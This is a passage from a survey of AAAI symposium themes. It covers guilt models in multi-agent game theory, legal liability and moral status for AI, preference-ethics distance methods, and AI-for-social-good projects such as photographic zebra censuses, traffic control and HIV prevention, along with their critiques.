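In the first version of the model, agents capable of guilt felt it whenever they defected, regardless of what their partner did. Guiltless defectors dominated at all three guilt penalties shown (0.5, 1.1 and 10). A repentant agent that meets one takes the guilt penalty and then loses 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, while the defector gains 18.

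In the second version, an agent felt guilty only if its partner had cooperated or also showed guilt. The repentant strategy now did well when guilt took 1.1 points from an agent's score, but not when it took 0.5 or 10. If an agent loses g points each time it feels guilty, two repentant agents each score 9 − g over the whole game. An agent that feels guilty every time but keeps defecting scores 18 − 10g against a repentant partner. When g is 1.1, repenting scores 7.9 and persisting scores 7. When g is 0.5, repenting scores 8.5 and persisting scores 13, so persisting is better. When g is 10, two repentant agents score −1 each, less than the 0 that guiltless defectors get from one another.

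This suggests that guilt can survive only if it depends on how others behave, but the result assumes that any agent can meet any other. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) placed agents in networks where they interacted only with their neighbours. Guilt that did not depend on the partner could survive there too, because guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from exploiters. These agents also avoided the loss of payoff that came with observing others' feelings.

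"Guilt" in these models is a penalty that an agent imposes on itself. Pereira and his co-authors acknowledge that it requires neither a particular kind of body nor any subjective feeling. The models are therefore informative about which rules would last if people could swap their software agents for more profitable ones, but they do not show that an agent can be moral. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) goes further and suggests building guilt into artificial agents to align them with human expectations. That would be much harder than simulating guilt, because a real agent would have to recognise wrongdoing, which in the simulations is always a move labelled "defect".

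### Who answers for harm

Peter Asaro's symposium paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, concerns a gap in the law that may leave people harmed by autonomous machines with nobody to hold responsible. Courts usually ask who intended the harm or should have foreseen it. The machine's makers and owners may not have been able to foresee what it did, and the machine is not a legal person that could stand trial or pay damages.

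Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath and a co-author of the 2002 monkey paper, saw less difficulty. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people are responsible for robots because they decide when and how to make them. If a dog or a car kills a child, its owner is not a murderer but may well be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, and she sees no reason to treat robots differently. She adds that surprising behaviour is no excuse, because designers have a duty to look for it. Her paper reprints the *Principles of Robotics*, a 2011 British document that she helped to write. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is for a car.

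Bryson's comparison works well when someone has been careless, but Asaro's problem is hardest when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still does something nobody could have predicted. A register of owners solves that problem only if the law also makes owners pay when they are not at fault, as many legal systems already do for dangerous animals. Bryson also says people have "perfect control" over how a robot is created, which is too strong for a system that learns. She replies that the principles behind machine learning are well understood, but someone can understand how a program was trained and still not know what it will do.

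### What people might owe a machine

Most of Bryson's paper is about moral patients. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A moral system should be coherent. This is her first axiom, and she compares an incoherent system to a law that nobody can enforce.
2. A moral system should change existing norms as little as possible, because large changes risk social disruption. This is her second axiom.
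3. Societies construct their ethics, so the moral status of AI is something people choose and not something they discover. Many societies already treat certain books and flags as moral patients.
4. People also design the machines. They have to decide what status to give a robot and, at the same time, what kind of robot to build.
5. Giving AI moral status would do little for people except flatter those who build it. It would also help manufacturers and politicians to shift blame onto machines, and might lead customers to spend on a robot what their children or parents need.
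6. The AI would not lose anything by going without moral status, as long as nobody designs it to suffer, to fear injury or to long for a higher position.
7. So, in her words, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

Bryson firmly holds that giving AI moral status is an avoidable choice, but says the case for avoiding it is still open to debate. Her argument depends heavily on its sixth step, which she supports by pointing out that many capable systems exist and none of them suffers. If some useful kind of intelligence turned out to require pain, she would want people to stop and work out laws and norms before continuing.

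The best objection she knows is that people who mistreat humanlike machines may come to treat other people or animals worse. To prevent this, she proposes designing robots that do not fool anyone into thinking they have feelings, and giving owners access to information about how the robots work.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. They hold that there could be AIs with no relevant differences from human beings, and that those AIs would deserve similar consideration. They count only psychological and social differences as directly relevant, such as the ability to reason, to feel pain or to be someone's friend, so being made of silicon would not by itself justify giving an AI less consideration.

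They reply to four objections. The first is that machines must lack something, such as consciousness or free will. They answer that even the best-known sceptics, among them the philosopher John Searle, have not ruled these out for every possible artificial being. The second is that destroying an AI matters less because it can be copied. They reply that some possible AIs would be as unique and fragile as people. They also deny that an AI would count for less because it is not human. They argue that if some members of a society turned out to have artificial brains that neither they nor their friends had known about, it would be cruel to lower their moral status.

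The last objection is that a machine owes its existence to its maker, so its maker may end it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-grade mind that costs $10 a month to maintain, and an owner who would rather spend the money on a magazine. They compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to save up for a boat, and who justify it by saying that he has had eight good years and would not otherwise have existed. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that creating such a being increases one's obligations to it.

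The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Bryson mainly discusses what to build, while Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss what people would owe to certain machines if they existed. They largely agree on what to build. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend an "Excluded Middle Policy" of creating only AIs whose moral status is clear one way or the other, and they count Bryson's position as a version of it. They also want a machine's appearance to prompt reactions that fit its moral status, which covers Bryson's demand that robots should not deceive.

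Bryson disagrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza about whether a society can be mistaken about moral status. She thinks ethics evolves along with society, and that people are wrong to see the end of legal slavery as simply the correction of an error. Schwitzgebel and Garza lean towards thinking there are moral facts, and they regard the expansion of rights in the twentieth century as progress towards recognizing them.

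This matters if a company builds, against everyone's advice, a machine that can plainly suffer. For Schwitzgebel and Garza, the machine has a claim on people whatever the law says. For Bryson, people would still have to decide whether to recognise that claim. But her first axiom makes it difficult to refuse, because a moral system is hardly coherent if it protects one being and not another with all the same relevant properties. Her argument is a good reason not to build such a machine, but it is much less useful once one exists.

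The Excluded Middle Policy is difficult to apply because someone has to know which cases are clear. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that serious theories of consciousness range from the view that everything is conscious to the view that only mature humans are, and only in their more reflective moments. They conclude that developing a good theory is a moral imperative if AI keeps advancing. The Spring series has since held symposia on the subject, including Towards Conscious AI Systems in 2019 and one on machine consciousness in April 2026.

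### Ethics gets its own conference

The next spring symposium on ethics was "AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents", held on 26–28 March 2018. Francesca Rossi of IBM, Brent Venable of Tulane University and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised it. In AAAI's call, they promised a scientific approach to the many opinions voiced about AI, on matters from unemployment to military use. dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* (2018) lists sixteen papers, including one by Mark Waser and David Kelley on designing a "conscious moral mind". Waser had chaired the 2014 safety symposium.

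Rossi and Venable also contributed a paper with Andrea Loreggia and Nicholas Mattei, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*. It treats a person's preferences and a set of ethical principles as two rankings of the same options and measures the distance between them. If the rankings are close enough, the person may take their first choice. If not, they have to move down their own list until they reach an option close enough to the ethically best one.

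Suppose a driver prefers the short route past a school, then the main road, then the ring road, and the ethical ranking is the reverse. The two rankings disagree about all three pairs of routes, so the driver cannot simply take the school route. The main road is the driver's second choice and only one place below the ethical favourite, so it may be an acceptable compromise. The method leaves the hard decisions to whoever writes the ethical ranking and sets the permitted distance between the two rankings, but it makes both the ethical ranking and the distance explicit.

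Stefania Costantini and her colleagues proposed a way for agents to monitor themselves while running. An engineer can test an agent before release, but if it goes on learning, the test may soon be out of date. Under their proposal, the agent keeps checking its own behaviour against rules written in interval temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold during a stretch of time. For example, a care robot might have a rule that it never goes more than four hours without offering a patient water. Perkins and Barto's 2002 method ruled out bad actions in advance, whereas this kind of check may detect a failure only after it has begun. However, the check does not require a mathematical model of the whole system. It can detect only failures that are covered by a written rule and that the agent can perceive.

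By the time these papers appeared, AI ethics had its own conference. The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery, took place in New Orleans in February 2018, with Rossi among its chairs. AAAI had already held a workshop under that name in Phoenix in February 2016, five weeks before the Stanford symposium. An earlier version of Kuipers's paper appeared at the workshop as *Human-Like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers 2016). The Spring series is supposed to turn away topics that already have a yearly conference, so a general symposium on AI ethics was now harder to justify.

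## AI for social good and human well-being

The symposia on social good were about what people should use AI for rather than how a machine should decide, which is the subject of machine ethics. A program that plans patrols against poachers, for example, can do good without containing any moral rules. But the organisers did not keep the two subjects strictly separate. Among the 2017 papers on social good, dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2017* (2017) lists Bendel's on an animal-friendly robot vacuum cleaner and another on "altruistic intelligence explosions".

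### From development to almost any problem

The series took up the subject on 22–24 March 2010 with Artificial Intelligence for Development, one of seven symposia that AAAI held in Palo Alto that spring. The chairs, Nathan Eagle and Eric Horvitz, wrote in the *Preface to the Proceedings* that they wanted to use AI to promote economic development and improve the lives of disadvantaged people. For example, diagnostic software could show which patients in a remote region most need the few doctors and vehicles available. They thought machine learning was especially promising because developing countries were generating unprecedented amounts of data on health, trade and migration. Much of this was still a hope, and they wrote that AI "may one day" help people respond to epidemics and natural disasters.

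Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, was also one of the thirteen organisers of AI for the Social Good, held on 27–29 March 2017. The symposium grew out of a workshop in Washington on 7 June 2016, one of five on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-sponsored around the country. AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium, which encourages debate about long-term computing research, also sponsored the workshop. The consortium published the symposium's call for papers less than two months after the workshop. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), came out in the same month as the symposium, and seven of its eleven authors also organised the symposium.

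The workshop had covered cities, sustainability, health and public welfare. The symposium added security. Computing Community Consortium's *AAAI Symposium on AI for Social Good* gives examples for all five areas:

- **Urban computing:** using the GPS tracks of taxis to find badly planned roads.
- **Healthcare:** pet robots that watch older people for signs of depression.
- **Public welfare and social justice:** identifying pupils who need extra help to finish high school.
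- **Sustainability:** recommending patrol routes to wildlife rangers.
- **Security:** deciding where to place decoys in a computer network to fool hackers.

The organisers welcomed "almost any real-world problem" that mattered to society and that AI might solve. This scope was much broader than in 2010, when the aim was to help disadvantaged people. It now also included work that benefited people who were well off, such as shortening their commutes.

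The organisers also planned to divide participants into interdisciplinary working groups. Each group would look for societal problems where AI might be useful, identify the difficulties in each field and suggest methods. The organisers wanted to show systems already in use, because practical difficulties often appear only outside the laboratory.

In their call, published by AAAI, the organisers complained that media-fuelled concerns about AI often overlooked its benefits. Hager and colleagues were more careful, considering work on ethical, safety and legal concerns legitimate while asking people not to ignore the benefits. The complaint is about how much attention each side gets, so it does not answer any particular concern. Some of the projects the organisers listed also raise concerns. For example, a system that identifies police officers likely to clash with the public may prevent harm,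 but it may also single out an officer who has done nothing wrong.

### What the projects measured

Conservationists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Parham, Crall and colleagues, in *Animal Population Censusing at Scale with Citizen Science and Photographic Identification*, replaced the catching with photography, since a zebra's stripes already identify it. Their estimate of the population is

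N = K × n / k,

where n is the number of animals photographed on the first day, K the number on the second day and k the number on both. Suppose volunteers photograph 100 zebras on the first day and 80 on the second, and 40 of the 80 also appear in the first day's pictures. Half of the second day's zebras are familiar, so the first day's 100 were probably about half of the population, which makes 200.

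The volunteers used ordinary cameras and were supposed to photograph the same side of every animal, because the markings differ between sides. Neural networks then found the animals in the pictures and labelled their species. A matching program ranked the pairs of pictures most likely to show the same animal, and human reviewers made the final decision on each pair.

Parham and colleagues ran two such censuses in Kenya. In March 2015, volunteers in 27 cars took 9,406 photographs in Nairobi National Park. In January 2016, volunteers in 121 cars took 40,810 photographs across the range of the endangered Grevy's zebra. The first census produced estimates of 119 ± 4 Masai giraffes and 2,307 ± 366 plains zebras, and the second 2,250 ± 93 Grevy's zebras. The plains zebra estimate is the least precise because volunteers photographed only about 55% of the estimated population, compared with 86% for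 Grevy's zebras.

The method assumes that all the animals are equally easy to photograph and that none arrive or leave between the two days. It also depends on accurate matching. If the reviewers in the example above missed 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to about 267. Without a census, it is hard to tell whether efforts to protect the zebras are working. Wildbook, an online platform that also identifies zebras from photographs, now lists 19,569 individual animals.

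Another 2017 paper was about a programme to treat children with diarrhoea, which kills more than 500,000 children under five each year. The best treatment combines oral rehydration salts with zinc. *Effectiveness of peer detailing in a diarrhea program in Nigeria* (2017), a related journal paper, describes a study of whether educators in Nigeria increased the use of this treatment by promoting it. The statisticians' contribution was to evaluate the programme, which can help a charity decide whether to spend its money on something else.

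Hager and colleagues reported results from Surtrac, a system that controls traffic lights in Pittsburgh. Stephen Smith, another of the symposium's organisers, developed it with his group at Carnegie Mellon University. Most traffic lights follow a fixed timetable based on average traffic, but Surtrac detects approaching traffic and allocates green time as it arrives. The first deployment cut travel times by 25%, waiting times by more than 40% and emissions by 21%.

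A more demanding test followed in a project to prevent HIV among homeless young people, an application the organisers had also listed. Social workers in such projects train a few young people as "peer leaders", who then talk to their friends. The standard method is to choose those with the most friends, but popular people often know one another. If two of them have ten friends each and share eight, together they reach only twelve. Replacing one of them with someone who has six different friends would raise the total to sixteen.

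*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (2020) describes how computer scientists and social workers spent several years developing an algorithm to choose peer leaders, testing it in small pilots. They then enrolled 713 young people at three sites over two years and compared the algorithm's choices with those of the standard method. Peer leaders may well help however they are chosen, so without this comparison the researchers could easily have credited the algorithm with what the peer leaders achieved.

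### Who decides what is good

The main objection to AI projects for social good is that researchers seldom define "good" or check whether they have done any. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, pointed out that the people who benefit from these projects usually do not pay for them. Unlike customers, who can stop buying a useless product, homeless teenagers cannot withdraw funding from an algorithm that does not help them.

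Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium, gave the example of "the drug problem", which might mean that people sell drugs, that users commit crimes or that users die. Someone worried about deaths might distribute an overdose antidote, while someone worried about sales might send out more police. If software uses past arrest records to decide where to send police, they will keep returning to the same districts and making more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the choice. Anti-poaching software can have a similar problem because game wardens' data are also biased, as Hager and colleagues acknowledged.

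To see whether researchers considered such questions, Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences, including 15 papers from the 2017 symposium. Most of the researchers took their problem definition from a partner outside academia, such as a city council, which usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described how several affected groups had helped to formulate the technical problem, and only one explicitly considered how a project's findings and the actions based on them might influence each other over time. Berendt warned that her method was simple and that many of the texts were very short, so the researchers may have considered more than they wrote down.

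She proposed "ethics pen-testing", named after the penetration tests in which security experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Outsiders, including people affected by a project, would challenge the claim that it does good. She conceded that this is harder than in computer security, where everyone agrees on what counts as a break-in, because a critic of a social project may be defending a goal that its designer rejects.

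The organisers of the 2017 symposium asked for work that tackled problems "in a measurable manner" and invited experts from the fields concerned. Measurement can show that a project has failed, and a partner such as a park authority will soon notice if its rangers ignore the patrol plans. These checks are only partial, because the partner is not the only interested party and a measure covers only what someone chose to count. If a city judges its traffic lights by how long drivers wait, for example, it can improve its score by making pedestrians wait longer.

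In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) acknowledged that social good had no accepted definition, but thought a loose one might help the field by attracting more researchers. At the conferences they surveyed, the number of papers in the field rose from 18 in 2008 to 246 in 2019.

Healthcare accounted for 32% of the 2019 papers, while agriculture, education, and social care and urban planning had received the least attention over the years. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because hospitals already hold data in a form algorithms can use, while data on social care often come from interviews and questionnaires. So researchers seem to choose problems partly for convenience, and a loose definition of social good makes that easier.

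Shi and colleagues also observed that much of the research had not yet had any tangible effect on society. Varshney and Mojsilović, who had both co-authored the 2017 paper on diarrhoea, reached a similar judgement in *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019). They thought there had been plenty of one-off demonstrations and that real impact would require shared tools, such as software that many organisations could use to analyse development reports.

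The organisers' answer therefore works for a project like the HIV trial, which had a clear goal and a fair comparison. Berendt's criticism applies better to the field as a whole, because much of its work did not yet have both by 2020.

### Well-being, from sleep to creativity

Takashi Kido of Teikyo University and Keiki Takadama of the University of Electro-Communications, both in Japan, have run the series' most persistent line of symposia, which is about the well-being of individuals. AAAI (2016) lists that year's symposium as "Well-Being Computing: AI Meets Health and Happiness Science". The 2017 call defined "wellbeing AI" as technology meant to promote happiness and maximise human potential. It described modern workplaces as a source of stress, unlimited caffeine, fast food and bad sleep.

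Happiness is hard to measure because it is subjective. A wristband can measure someone's pulse during the night but not how rested they feel in the morning. The 2017 organisers wanted to find ways to express such private knowledge explicitly and in numbers. Most of that year's papers were about health and related topics, such as depression, the online behaviour of lonely people, and robots that encourage older people to talk. Takadama co-wrote two papers on estimating sleep stages.

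By 2022 the title had become "How Fair is Fair? Achieving Wellbeing AI", although only one of the seven full papers that Robophilosophy lists had fairness in its title. Others covered cognitive bias in spoken conversation and whether robots in shops should manipulate customers. Takadama and his colleagues contributed a study of the best temperatures for a nap. Martin Spathelf and Oliver Bendel presented SPACE THEA, a voice assistant meant to show empathy to astronauts on the way to Mars. They tried it in seven scenarios involving technical crises and personal problems. These scenarios can show that the assistant responds sensibly, but not that it would make a lonely astronaut feel better.

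Stelios Boulitsakis-Logothetis's paper on fairness was about a naive Bayes classifier for data with several sensitive features, such as sex and ethnicity. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely each answer is by combining the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. A bank might use one to predict whether loan applicants will repay, based on their incomes, jobs and addresses. One common standard of fairness requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from every group.

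Having several sensitive features makes this harder, because a bank can treat men and women equally, and two ethnic groups equally, and still be unfair to some combinations. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply from each ethnic group, and the bank approves these shares:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethnic group | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Second ethnic group | 40% | 80% | 60% |
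| Both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All the totals are equal, but a woman in the first group is half as likely to be approved as a man in the same group. The bank could correct this by approving 60% of each of the four combinations. If its original decisions had all been right, 20 in every 100 would now be wrong, because it would refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who would not. The actual loss of accuracy is hard to measure. If the bank's records reflect past discrimination, a classifier that departs from them may look less accurate than it is.

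The 2024 symposium turned to generative AI. Kido's opening talk covered how ChatGPT would decide the trolley problem. Bendel spoke about an app feature for blind people that uses GPT-4, and he and Stefanie Hauske presented a paper on using customised chatbots for independent study. In the title of the April 2026 symposium, the organisers asked whether AI would "light up human creativity or replace it". AI had mostly been presented in 2017 as a way to measure or improve people's health, but by 2026 the organisers were also asking whether it might make people's lives worse.

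### Disaster response

The Fall series held a symposium on social good in November 2025. The following April, the AAAI spring programme included AI+HADR, which covers humanitarian assistance and disaster response (HADR). Eagle and Horvitz had hoped in 2010 that AI would support this work.

Berendt's question of what the problem is becomes easier to answer after a disaster such as an earthquake, because nearly everyone agrees. People may still disagree about whom to help first. For example, software that finds collapsed buildings in satellite images could direct rescuers to people trapped under rubble, but it would miss a village with intact houses and dry wells.
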